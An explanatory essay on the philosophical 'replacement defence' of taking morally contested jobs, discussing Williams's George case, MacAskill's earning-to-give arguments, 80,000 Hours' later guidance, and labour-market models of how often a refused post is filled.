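# "If I don't take the job, someone worse will": the replacement defence of morally contested work

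## What the replacement defence claims

The replacement defence is the argument that refusing morally contested work would achieve nothing, because somebody else would take the job and might do more damage in it. Work is contested in this sense when many people think it wrong because of the harm it contributes to. Applicants use the defence for jobs in weapons research, finance or the oil industry, and governments use it for arms exports. Philosophers have argued over it since the 1970s, often using one invented case.

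The case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work, partly because poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support the family, and the strain of this is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist is not too keen on it himself, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will not go away if George refuses. He knows the post would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. Alarm about that zeal is part of his reason for helping George. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.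 Williams asks what George should do.

The older chemist conflates two arguments, which support different conclusions. The first is that the laboratory's work will continue whether or not George takes the job, and the second is that it will go faster without him.

### Direct effect and difference made

Suppose an arms manufacturer offers an engineer a job where her work would add 100 units of harm to the world. Those 100 units are the direct effect of her holding the job, which is the good and harm she does in it, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. The difference made, also called counterfactual impact, is the outcome if she takes the job minus the outcome if she refuses it. It therefore depends on her replacement, the person who would hold the job if she turned it down.

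| What happens if she refuses | Harm if she takes the job | Harm if she refuses | Difference made by taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally harmful replacement takes the post | 100 | 100 | None |
| A more harmful replacement takes it | 100 | 120 | 20 units less harm |
| A less harmful replacement takes it | 100 | 80 | 20 units more harm |
| Nobody takes it | 100 | 0 | 100 units more harm |

Her direct effect is the same in every row. The replacement defence lives in the top two.

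The same subtraction applies to good work. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a post where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. Anyone who dismisses the harm of a weapons job because others would do it should also discount a surgeon's operations in the same way. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted this reasoning and later apologised for oversimplifying it. Its retraction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), criticises people's use of the argument both to dismiss the harm in a questionable job and to conclude that they would do little good at an excellent nonprofit. In both cases, the existence of a replacement shows that the difference made is smaller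 than the direct effect, but not necessarily small. If a job does a great deal of harm, even half of its direct effect is a large difference.

The difference made is harder to work out than it looks in the table. The applicant has to be compared with the person who would actually get the job. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines replaceability in terms of "the next most likely candidate", who may well be an ordinary professional rather than the most ruthless person the applicant can imagine. A full count would also include what the replacement does if he doesn't get the job. If George takes the post, his zealous contemporary will do something else, perhaps in another weapons laboratory.

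Some effects also depend on who takes the job. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists several harms that can remain even if someone else would have taken it, including damage to the holder's character and reputation, and the signal to other people that such jobs are acceptable. These count as part of the difference a person makes by taking the job, because they happen only if that person takes it. Williams, however, thought that guesses about remote effects of this kind were usually very uncertain, and that George was not a public enough figure for his example to influence anyone.

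### The two versions of the argument

The no-difference version is the one people usually mean by "if I don't do it, someone else will". Set out in steps, it runs:

1. If you refuse the job, someone else will fill it (the filling premise).
2. That person will do just as much harm in it as you would (the harm premise).
3. Only the difference made matters morally (the difference-only premise).
4. So the harm done in the job gives you no reason to refuse it.

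Jonathan Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, begins with a scientist who is taking up work on improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly in Glover's example, that someone else will do it if he does not. Tony Blair, as British prime minister, applied the same argument to a whole industry in July 2002. He said that Britain could shut down its defence industry, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

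The less-harm version changes the harm premise, and the conclusion changes with it:

1. If you refuse the job, someone else will fill it.
2. That person will do more harm in it than you would.
3. Only the difference made matters morally.
4. So the harm done in the job gives you a reason to take it.

Scott Wisor (2014) named this predicament in the title of his paper, *The moral problem of worse actors*. Both versions depend on the replacement doing at least as much harm as the applicant would. They fail if the next candidate is more scrupulous or less skilled at the harmful part of the work.

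The two conclusions are easy to confuse, but the no-difference version only removes a reason against the job, while the less-harm version adds a reason to take it. If the engineer's replacement would also do 100 units of harm, the harm drops out of her decision, and her reasons for taking the job must come from elsewhere, such as the salary, the interest of the work, or what she would do with the money. If George's rival were no keener than he is, George could still point to his family's needs, but he could not say, as he could under the less-harm version, that he was taking the job to hold back chemical weapons. When the engineer's replacement would do 120 units of harm, the 20 units she would prevent count in favour of the job even if it paid no better than the alternatives. MacAskill makes this point about a financial trader who avoids the most damaging trades. The engineer can claim credit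 only for those 20 units, however, because she would still do the other 100 herself.

The versions also rely on the difference-only premise to different degrees. The no-difference version needs the claim that only the difference you make matters. If it also matters that you are the one doing the harm, there is still a reason against the job even when refusing would change nothing. In a standard example, given by 80,000 Hours, a hitman is about to shoot someone, and it is still wrong to shoot the victim yourself a moment earlier. The less-harm version can reach its conclusion from a much weaker premise, that the difference you make matters to some extent, which few moral theories deny. But this premise does not show that the reason for taking the job is decisive. To show that, the defence must establish either that the reduction in harm outweighs whatever else counts against the work, or that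 only the difference you make matters.

Then there is the filling premise, which Williams settles by stipulation. The post will "certainly" go to the rival, though the rival is merely "likely" to show more zeal. Applicants outside philosophy examples have to deal in probabilities. If *h* is the harm you would do, *r* the harm your replacement would do and *p* the chance that anyone fills the post, then the harm you should expect to add by taking the job is

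*h* − *p* × *r*.

If an equally harmful replacement is 95% likely to fill the post, the engineer adds 100 − 95 = 5 units of expected harm by taking it. Strictly, then, the no-difference version holds only when a replacement is certain. The less-harm version can hold without that certainty. If the replacement would do 120 units, the two sides balance when *p* is 100/120, or about 83%. Above that figure, she can expect to reduce harm by taking the job. At 80%, she can expect to add 4 units, even though the replacement would do more harm than she would.

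Taking the job can also change who gets hurt, even if it makes no difference to the total harm. MacAskill points out that a commodities trader would not make the same trades as his replacement, so his taking the job leaves some people worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if he does less harm overall.

### Permissible, best, or blameworthy

Even if all the premises about George's laboratory are true, it is not obvious which claim they support. Someone who asks whether George should take the job may be asking whether taking it is permissible, whether it is the best thing he could do, or whether he would be to blame for the weapons the laboratory produced.

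An option can have good results on balance and still be impermissible. In its guide to harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours compares such an option to killing one person and using the organs to save five. It distinguishes this from cases like telling a lie to save three lives, where the harm is of a kind that a good enough result can justify. Calculating the difference a worker makes doesn't settle which case the contested job resembles, unless we also accept the difference-only premise. Michael Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, thinks that some jobs are wrong in themselves. One of his examples, developing ever more lethal agents of microbial warfare, is very close to George's case.

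A job can be permissible without being the best option. The replacement defence compares taking one post with refusing it, but the engineer who saves 20 units at the arms manufacturer might have saved 50 somewhere else. In that case, the less-harm version gives her a true but insufficient reason to take the job. This is easy to miss in George's story because he has almost no other options. Williams conceded that invented examples arbitrarily cut down the alternatives, and that this one was particularly open to the complaint. MacAskill asks only which careers are "ethically preferable", and says explicitly that he is not asking what anyone is obliged to do. Cholbi does ask about obligation, and holds that nobody has to choose the job that does the most good. Part of his argument also relies on replacement. His biochemist, Gina, may turn down a job lobbying for a life-saving drug because several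 of her classmates could do it just as well and nothing makes it her duty in particular. The availability of other candidates can therefore be used to argue that people may refuse a good job, as well as that they may take a bad one.

Blame for past harm depends on how far the harm was the job holder's doing, and people do seem to let replaceability affect their judgement of this. In *If not me, then who?*, the psychologists Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg (2024) asked participants to judge contributors to a joint success. In one example, a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship in a village that has three other carpenters and three other blacksmiths but only one other tailor. Across three experiments, participants held contributors less responsible the easier they would have been to replace. However, all the outcomes were good, and the model behind the experiments deals with causal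 responsibility, leaving out the intentions and character that moral blame also depends on. The experiments therefore don't show that people excuse a replaceable weapons chemist to the same degree, let alone that they should.

A column at the website Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don't do it somebody else will*, takes the opposite view on the moral question. It argues that if one of a group of young men is going to rob an old man whatever happens, the one who does it is no less guilty because a friend would have done it otherwise. That seems right about blame. But the column also claims that even consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an action depends on its consequences, cannot support the replacement defence, because on such theories any action with a bad consequence is wrong. This confuses an action's direct effect with the difference it makes. In the plainest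 form of consequentialism, an action is right when it has the best consequences of the available actions, and an action with terrible consequences can meet that test if every alternative is worse. Williams thought it obvious that a utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures outcomes by happiness, would tell George to take the job.

The main positions on the replacement defence differ over its premises. Some people hold that only the difference made counts, as Glover does according to course notes from Pomona College, *Making No Difference* (2021). They accept the difference-only premise, so for them the defence depends on the facts about the vacancy. Williams, who thought it would be wrong for George to accept, rejects that premise because it doesn't leave enough room for integrity, meaning acting on one's own deepest moral commitments. Critics who appeal to complicity also reject it, because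 they think taking part in a wrong is wrong even when others are ready to do the same. Others ask what all the applicants should do together, and object to treating the filling premise as a fixed fact, since it is true only because enough applicants are willing. Someone who accepts the whole moral theory can still deny the filling premise or the harm premise because they have doubts about the job market or the applicant's own restraint.

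## The case for taking the job

William MacAskill defends some contested jobs without assuming that only the difference a person makes matters. He holds that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career. Other considerations, such as rights and integrity, can also matter, but he spends much of his paper arguing that they count against fewer jobs than people think.

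He ranks careers only by a person's reasons to help others, leaving aside her own interests and the question of obligation. A career could therefore rank first even if it required too great a sacrifice to be anyone's duty. His applicants plan to give away much of what they earn, unlike George, who needed the salary from the chemical weapons job to support his family.

### From charity work to well-paid work

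MacAskill starts from the common view that charity work is the most ethical career because it makes a difference. His imaginary graduate, Sophie, can work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays an average of $150,000 a year, donate $100,000 of it and live on the same $50,000. He thinks she would do far more good by donating. Her donations would pay for two charity workers. She could also give to the most effective charities, and MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in the developing world achieve 60 times as much per dollar as the median one. If she later decided that another cause mattered more, she could redirect her donations more easily than she could retrain.

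His remaining argument is about replacement. If the charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she adds only one. Somebody would replace Sophie in the well-paid job too, but that person would probably give away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do would not happen without her.

MacAskill then combines these points into a rough multiple. Suppose Sophie's donations pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good she would have done in that job would have happened anyway. Donating then makes 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much difference as taking the charity job. He calls the inputs conservative, but they are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the replacement would have achieved nine-tenths as much as Sophie, as in his own example, the multiple is 200, and if the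 charity could find no substitute at all, it is 20. The calculation also counts everything the two new workers do as Sophie's contribution, although they would have done something else if she had not funded their posts.

He draws two conclusions. The Weak Claim is that it is typically ethically better to donate from a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career than to work for a charity. He calls a career innocuous if there is no strong non-consequentialist reason against it, meaning one that does not depend on overall results. His examples are pharmacy, engineering and flying aircraft. The Strong Claim is that it is often better to donate from a higher-paid, morally controversial career than from a lower-paid, innocuous one. There typically is a strong non-consequentialist reason against controversial careers, which for him include petrochemicals, the arms industry and some financial speculation.

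Only the Strong Claim is about contested jobs, and the 40-fold advantage does not apply to it. Sophie could also donate from the innocuous job, so only the extra money from the controversial one counts in its favour. MacAskill expects it to pay more because fewer people want such work. This is in tension with his later assumption that more people want these jobs than can get them. High pay may still attract plenty of applicants, but if distaste for the work is strong enough to raise the salary, it is also some reason to doubt that an equally good candidate is available.

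### When nobody is worse off

The obvious objection to the Strong Claim is that Sophie would be hurting some people to help others, like the surgeon in Transplant, the organ-harvesting case. MacAskill agrees that the surgeon acts wrongly. But the surgeon's victim would otherwise have lived, and he thinks the supposed victims of a contested job often lose nothing when a particular person takes it.

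His example is a petrochemical company that wants to hire Sophie as an engineer. The argument runs:

1. The company's carbon emissions harm everyone in the world by a small amount.
2. If Sophie refuses the job, someone else will take it.
3. She would cause no more emissions than that person, and perhaps fewer, because she cares about the harm.
4. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job.
5. The people who benefit from her donations are better off.

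MacAskill then argues that the worst-off people in the world, if they were well informed, would all ask her to take the job, since they might gain from it and could not lose. He thinks it would be perverse to prefer an innocuous career for their sake if it paid substantially less.

If the premises are true, this is a good answer to anyone who objects on the victims' behalf, but the third step is doubtful. MacAskill sees no reason to think that Sophie would cause more emissions than her replacement, but his own charity example suggests one. In that example, he assumes that when a charity selects its staff well, the runner-up is slightly worse at the job. Likewise, if an oil company that selects well offers Sophie the job, she is presumably better than the runner-up at producing oil and petrochemicals. The company may therefore produce slightly more with her than without her, unless she uses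 her skill to cut emissions or deliberately holds back.

*The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post about banking, notes a version of this problem. It calls the assumption that the applicant would be better at the job than her replacement "slightly dodgy", because the choice between top candidates is probably close to random. It also leaves open whether more skilled staff make a harmful industry better or worse. In Sophie's case the difference may well be tiny, and her donations could easily do more good than the extra emissions did harm. But she could no longer say that nobody was worse off, and would have to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains.

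MacAskill compares Sophie to Jim, from Williams's other well-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes to the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied twenty local people to a wall and are about to kill them to deter protest against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and both the captives and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

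Williams supposed that the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should shoot. He objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious by ignoring the difference between Jim killing someone and Pedro killing someone because Jim refused. MacAskill builds on Williams's concession that Jim may kill a person who would have died anyway when this saves others. Like Jim, Sophie makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and what she does to her supposed victims is much less drastic than killing them.

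The comparison leaves out Williams's opposite verdict on George, whose decision is about a job. Williams suggests that it may matter whether the people at risk are "actual, and there" or are hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. The victims of climate change, like those in George's case, mostly belong to the second group. Jim's captives are begging him to shoot, and he knows what will happen if he refuses. Sophie has to imagine what distant strangers would say if they knew enough about her plans, and guess how her replacement would behave over a whole career. MacAskill grants the verdict on George for the sake of argument and treats integrity as a separate objection, which he answers partly with the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm to fund Karl Marx.

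### When the harm falls on different people

Carbon emissions suit MacAskill's argument because they affect everyone, no matter who causes them. Financial trading is harder for him to defend because a trader and her replacement would hurt different people. He imagines a philanthropist whose speculation makes the price of wheat more volatile, which hurts the global poor. The people who lose because she took the job instead of her replacement would not ask her to take it.

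Here MacAskill relies on the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. The trader wants money to donate, and would choose a harmless job if it paid as well. The harm to wheat buyers is a side effect, whereas the surgeon in Transplant kills to get the organs. Many philosophers think harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means. In the Trolley case, someone diverts a runaway train from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Tactical Bombing, a pilot destroys a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing some civilians will die. MacAskill thinks both actions can be right, and he uses them to sort the trader's options.

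| Job | Compared with the replacement | MacAskill's parallel | When the job is preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrochemical engineer | Same victims, no more harm | Jim | When the extra donations do good |
| Trader who avoids the most damaging trades | Different victims, less harm | Trolley | Possibly even if it pays no more |
| Trader who does as much harm or more | Different victims, no less harm | Tactical Bombing | Only if the donations do much more good than the trading does harm |

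The last row limits the argument. MacAskill accepts that it is worse to cause a harm than it is good to produce a benefit of the same size. He does not think a bomber could justify the deaths of 100 civilians by saving 101 others, and he would hold the trader to the same standard. He doesn't say what ratio of benefit to harm would be enough.

A critic might reply that no ratio is enough if the people who lose are different from the people who gain. But everyday actions also have large long-run effects, as MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument*. They argue that, on plausible assumptions about those effects, the usual non-consequentialist constraints on doing harm imply that we should do as little as possible with our lives. Anyone who condemns the trader merely for changing who suffers has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't condemn ordinary life. One possible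 explanation is that the trader can foresee what kind of harm her work does and roughly who will suffer it, whereas most people can't do this for the distant effects of their daily routine.

The appeal to side effects also fits some contested jobs better than others. A wheat trader can make her profit without anybody going hungry. But a chemist who makes a nerve agent more lethal does so on purpose, even if he only wants the salary and plans to give it away. MacAskill lists the arms industry among controversial careers, but his argument about the wheat trader supports working in finance much better than it supports designing weapons.

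### How far the Schindler example goes

MacAskill expects readers to find the Strong Claim counterintuitive, so he supports it with a historical case. Oskar Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, produced munitions for their army, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill thinks we would admire this even if Schindler could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people. He concludes that working for an immoral organisation is not always immoral, and that anyone who objects to his view on grounds of harm has to explain why Schindler acted well.

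Schindler's life was more complicated than the example suggests. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Oskar Schindler*, he was a Nazi Party member and a German spy who went to occupied Kraków in 1939 to get rich. He took over an enamelware factory that the Germans had confiscated from its Jewish owners, and later brought in Jewish forced labourers because they cost less than Polish workers. Survivors recall that he treated them well, but he decided only gradually to use his wealth and position to protect them. He did his most important rescue work in the last months of the war, at an armaments factory in Brünnlitz with about 1,000 Jewish prisoners. The factory produced only one wagonload of ammunition, and he faked the production figures to stop the SS from closing the camp. He spent his fortune on keeping the prisoners alive.

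Schindler therefore didn't do what MacAskill recommends, which is to choose a harmful line of work in order to do good with it. People admire him for what he did with the factory, not for taking it over in 1939. His example supports someone who already holds a bad position and sees a chance to use it to protect people. A graduate choosing between an oil company and a pharmacy is in a quite different situation.

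Schindler also had advantages that most employees lack. He controlled the factory and could decide how little it produced, whereas a junior engineer who worked that badly would probably lose her job. The people he saved were among those the Nazi system was exploiting and killing, but the wheat trader's donations may go to different people from those who pay more for bread. The good Schindler did at Brünnlitz was also far greater than the harm, since he saved about a thousand lives and the factory produced only a wagonload of ammunition.

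MacAskill is right that Schindler is a counterexample to a flat ban on working for immoral organisations. But the Strong Claim is that a controversial career is *often* the better choice, and one extraordinary case can't show how often that is true. MacAskill later helped write an 80,000 Hours guide to harmful jobs that treats Schindler's situation as an emergency.

### Whether the argument has a limit

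The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, objects that if a willing replacement can justify working in petrochemicals, perhaps it can justify any work. The post says that if someone equally qualified is willing to do the work, and you think you would do less harm or more good than they would, then "no job is off limits", from drug dealing to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill had just announced that only a small proportion of people should take high-paying jobs in order to donate. The post describes his explanation as puzzling because he mostly said that good causes were short of talent rather than money, and did not mention the harm that such jobs might do.

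In his paper, MacAskill had tried to block the objection by separating controversial careers from what he calls reprehensible ones, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer or child trafficker. He says that the non-consequentialist reasons against reprehensible careers are typically much stronger, which is partly why such careers are usually illegal. He adds that these careers could not be justified even on consequentialist grounds, because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do the work, and if she did, she would find it harder to persuade others to become philanthropists and might discredit the whole idea.

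The blog post disputes those consequentialist grounds. Some people who think of themselves as good commit terrible crimes, as Hannah Arendt argued in her book on the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres, and the author suspects that many dealers justify themselves much as MacAskill's banker would. Reputation doesn't separate bankers from drug dealers either, because many people came to dislike bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, while people in parts of Mexico and Colombia venerate drug dealers.

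This seems fair but incomplete. Commenters on the Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011) had already argued over the same point. One replied that a hit man who donated his fees would persuade nobody else to give to charity, whereas a banker might persuade many. That may well be true, but it makes the wrongness of contract killing depend on publicity, since a hit man who donated in secret would neither inspire anyone to give nor put anyone off.

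The post, though, sets aside MacAskill's non-consequentialist reasons, which he relies on most. But his test for harm does not obviously rule out the hit man. Suppose a gang has ten killers and will certainly have a particular man shot. If you take the contract and donate the fee, your victim is no worse off than he would have been and some strangers are better off, as in the petrochemical case. You do intend the death, but so does Jim, and MacAskill thinks Jim should shoot. So MacAskill needs some further reason to condemn the hit man.

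In a comment on the Uehiro Centre's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a way to distinguish reprehensible careers from controversial ones. He suggested that reprehensible careers involve actions that are immoral in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. Controversial careers are questionable, if at all, only because of contingent, indirect effects, which we might do better to blame on the system as a whole than on any one participant. A hit man violates his victim's right to life even if others would have done the killing. A law-abiding trader may contribute to harm without violating anyone's rights, so it is reasonable for her to ask what would have happened without her.

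The post agreed that this could work in most cases, but raised two doubts. First, if people have a right to adequate food, legal speculation that causes hunger might still violate that right. Second, sharing the blame does not always reduce it. If ten hit men each give a victim a dose of poison that is fatal only when combined with the other nine, their work still seems reprehensible.

The poisoners are a good reply to the idea that we should blame the system when many people contribute. They are less of a problem for the rest of Chappell's proposal, because all ten mean the victim to die and have a plan to kill him, unlike traders in a wheat market. Jim's case is more awkward, because shooting a captive is direct and deliberate killing, and so seems to belong with what the hit man does. If Jim should shoot, as both Williams and MacAskill think, then either even a gross violation of someone's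 rights can sometimes be justified, or the captives' pleas mean that he doesn't violate their rights. Neither explanation helps the hit man, because his victim has not begged him to fire and firing saves nobody, although his donations might save others.

Chappell's line seems roughly right, but it is unclear in the cases where the replacement defence is most tempting. George's work in the laboratory would make it easier for other people to kill, though he would kill nobody himself. Whether that counts as an indirect effect or as part of a wrong depends on a theory of complicity, which Chappell's comment does not include.

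### The later, more cautious position

80,000 Hours once used the replacement argument to defend going into banking, with few reservations. Its post *The replaceability effect* describes someone who enters investment banking and gives away half of what she earns. 80,000 Hours reasoned that her replacement would donate fairly little, since the top fifth of spenders give about 0.4% of their spending to charity, and would probably care less about ethics when the job left room for choice. It dismissed the worry that taking the job would signal approval of banking, because you would have to be "a particularly messianic figure" for your choice to have that effect.

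The organisation's guide to harmful jobs, by MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, instead advises that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to pursue a career with seriously harmful direct effects, even when the overall benefits seem larger. 80,000 Hours first published the guide in June 2017, two years after Todd retracted the organisation's earlier emphasis on replaceability, and updated it in March 2023. This advice does not strictly contradict the Strong Claim, because a controversial career need not be seriously harmful. But the default now depends on the direct effects of the work, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

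In the guide, 80,000 Hours gives five reasons for the default:

- **Rights.** The job may violate people's rights or break other basic moral rules, and most ethicists would allow that only in exceptional circumstances.
- **Hidden harms.** Besides harming the holder's character and reputation and making such jobs look acceptable, the work may sap her motivation and teach her skills that lose their value if the industry shrinks.
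- **Error.** The benefits are probably smaller than they look. An option that seems unusually good has often come out on top partly because someone overestimated it, and people are prone to deceive themselves when they stand to gain money or status.
- **Moral uncertainty and cooperation.** In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so it would be rash to act as if nothing but consequences could matter. People who think the job is wrong may also refuse to work with you later.
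- **Better alternatives.** There is often a harmless job nearby that is almost as good. Someone who wants to earn money for charity can go into venture capital instead of marketing financial products deceptively.

The warning about error applies especially to the replacement defence. An applicant who relies on the less-harm version has to predict how she would behave in the job and how the person who would otherwise take it would behave. She may never have met that person, and she has an interest in thinking better of herself than of them. The point about alternatives is just as damaging to the Strong Claim, which holds only if the controversial job is better than the best innocuous one.

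MacAskill and Todd allow exceptions. Their rough impression from the philosophical literature is that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and stricter opponents of doing harm might want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, 2 to 5 times may be enough. These figures assume that the sizes of the harms and benefits are known, which an applicant never knows, so in practice she should be more careful than the figures suggest. If the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, MacAskill and Todd say she should ask whether she would be harming people as a means to her end, whether they consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If any answer is unfavourable, she should probably turn the job down.

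In the guide, MacAskill and Todd apply this to a finance job that pays $200,000, from which the holder donates $50,000 a year. Their unit is the value of giving one dollar to a random American. They estimate that a dollar to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, is worth at least 20 units. Using a 2016 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, they put a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation at about four times that, or 80 units. The donations are then worth 50,000 × 80 = $4 million a year on this scale, and would save about seven lives. One estimate puts the harm that a finance worker does to the American economy at about 30% of salary, which they give as roughly $70,000 a year. Their own estimate for jobs that make a financial crisis more likely is $42,000. On these figures, the benefits are 57 to 95 times the harm.

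Those donation values are now a decade old, and GiveWell's spending has changed since. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered only grants it expected to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and it estimates that its grants averaged 16 times the benchmark. These figures can't be put directly into the old calculation, because GiveWell's benchmark differs from the one used there, a dollar given to a random American.

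The result depends very little on replacement. MacAskill and Todd note that the $70,000 figure doesn't fully allow for someone else doing much of the harm anyway, so they are comparing the donations with something close to the banker's whole direct effect. The donations justify the job, if anything does. The result therefore offers little support to applicants who use the replacement defence but intend to keep their salaries. Without the donations, according to the guide, working in finance in a way that raises the risk of a crisis is arguably wrong.

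The ratio also falls quickly if the details change. If the same person could donate $40,000 from a harmless job, the finance job would add only $10,000 in donations, worth $800,000 on the guide's scale, or between 11 and 19 times the harm. If instead the losses fell on people as poor as GiveDirectly's recipients, as they might in MacAskill's wheat example, each dollar of loss would count as at least $20, and the full $50,000 in donations would do at most three to five times as much good as the trading did harm. Nobody has measured the harm done by an individual wheat trader, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the guide's large margin depends heavily on who bears the losses.

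MacAskill and Todd also list jobs that are probably too harmful to take even for someone who donates, though they describe the list as guesswork. The list includes factory farming, marketing for tobacco and gambling companies, lobbying for certain industries, and weapons development, which would cover George's laboratory. They say oil and gas "might also qualify", but they haven't looked into it much. In the 2013 paper, MacAskill used a petrochemical job as his main example of a job whose victims would want you to take it.

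MacAskill and Todd are slightly more open to people entering a harmful industry to improve it, for example by working on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions there or to develop better welfare standards. This is the less-harm version of the defence combined with a plan for reform. They recommend caution and outside advice, but think this could be justified if the expected benefits were something like 100 times the harm. They find it easier to accept if the person's own job doesn't involve hurting the animals directly. But someone who never handles the animals will also have fewer chances to treat them better than her replacement would.

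## Whether a refused job is filled, and by whom

For applicants who plan to keep their salaries, the replacement defence depends on what the employer does if they refuse the job, and on who takes it instead.

80,000 Hours has not always been consistent about how much replacement reduces a worker's impact. Its early post on banking claimed only that replacement makes the harm "somewhat less than it first appears". But in the organisation's 2015 retraction, Benjamin Todd admitted that it had sometimes suggested a worker's direct impact was "typically near zero" after subtracting what the replacement would have done. He corrected this to say that the difference made is merely smaller than the direct effect, and he thought it was very hard to know how much smaller. The employer might find nobody else at the same salary, the runner-up might be much worse at the work, or whoever would have taken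 the job might do something else that matters. One of his suggestions was to ask the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire the applicant, and if they would leave the post empty, the defence doesn't apply.

### Hiring by threshold

The replacement defence assumes a fixed number of posts with a queue of candidates for each. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that many firms instead hire everyone who meets a set standard. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he believes does nothing unethical and which he describes as expanding as fast as it can find people able to do the work. Someone who joins such a firm displaces nobody, and the firm would be one person smaller if they refused, so the difference they make by joining is the full direct effect of their work.

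Economists might expect such a firm to raise its pay until it had all the staff it wanted. Kuhn replies that technical talent may be so scarce that higher pay would attract few extra people, and that firms with high profit margins can afford to hire somewhat irrationally. He admits that his evidence from software and finance is anecdotal.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano, who had also written about replaceability, asked how the threshold was set. A trading firm wants anyone who will earn it more than they cost. As more traders enter the sector, each new one adds less profit, so firms raise their standards. As traders leave, firms lower them. If you turn down the job, a firm somewhere in the sector may eventually lower its standards slightly and hire someone who would otherwise have just missed out. Christiano therefore expected the long-run result to look much more like ordinary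 supply and demand than like a firm left one person short.

This seems right for trading, where firms compete for the same profits, though the adjustment may take years. It also makes the harm premise harder to defend, because someone hired to a lower standard will often be less skilled at the harmful work too.

Kuhn also argued that hiring decisions are so opaque that it is nearly impossible to work out what would have happened. Christiano agreed that the situation was uncertain, but saw no reason why this uncertainty should favour the assumption that one refusal means one fewer worker. He preferred to start from the simple economic estimate and depart from it only for a clear reason.

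### The chain of moves

Even when an employer fills the post, it matters where the replacement comes from. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, uses "Simple Analysis" for the view that an applicant need only compare herself with her immediate replacement. He rejects this view because of the Iteration Effect, in which the replacement usually leaves or passes up another job, somebody else takes that job, and so on. His Sophisticated Analysis counts the effects of every step.

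Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples turns down the arms manufacturer, and within a week the company hires a man from a rival arms company. If the rival can't replace him, the industry is one engineer short, and her refusal has prevented a good deal of harm even though the job she refused was filled. If the company had instead hired a man who was building bridges, the arms industry would have no vacancy and the bridge builders would be one engineer short.

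The engineer who refuses the job also takes work elsewhere. If she takes the job her replacement left at the bridge company, the two have swapped places, and the only differences are in how well and how scrupulously each does the work. An applicant who considers only her immediate replacement will miss these further moves. She can't trace the whole chain, but a simple model of the labour market can estimate how many jobs in the industry disappear, on average, by the end of it.

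### What happens when one worker withdraws

The estimate uses two elasticities and the number of people the industry employs, *L*. The elasticity of labour supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when the wage rises by 1%. The elasticity of labour demand, *d*, is the percentage by which the number of jobs on offer falls when the wage rises by 1%.

When one worker withdraws, employers are one person short and the wage rises slightly, by a fraction *x*. The higher wage draws in *s* × *x* × *L* new workers and leads employers to cut *d* × *x* × *L* jobs. The market settles when the new workers and the lost jobs together account for the one missing person:

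*s* × *x* × *L* + *d* × *x* × *L* = 1

Solving for *x* gives 1 ÷ [*L* × (*s* + *d*)]. The number of new workers, which is also the share of the withdrawn labour that other people replace, is therefore

*s* ÷ (*s* + *d*).

If the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, other workers replace 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, of the labour withdrawn. In an industry of 1,000 people, one person's withdrawal would raise the wage by 0.04%, which would attract 0.8 of a worker and eliminate 0.2 of a job.

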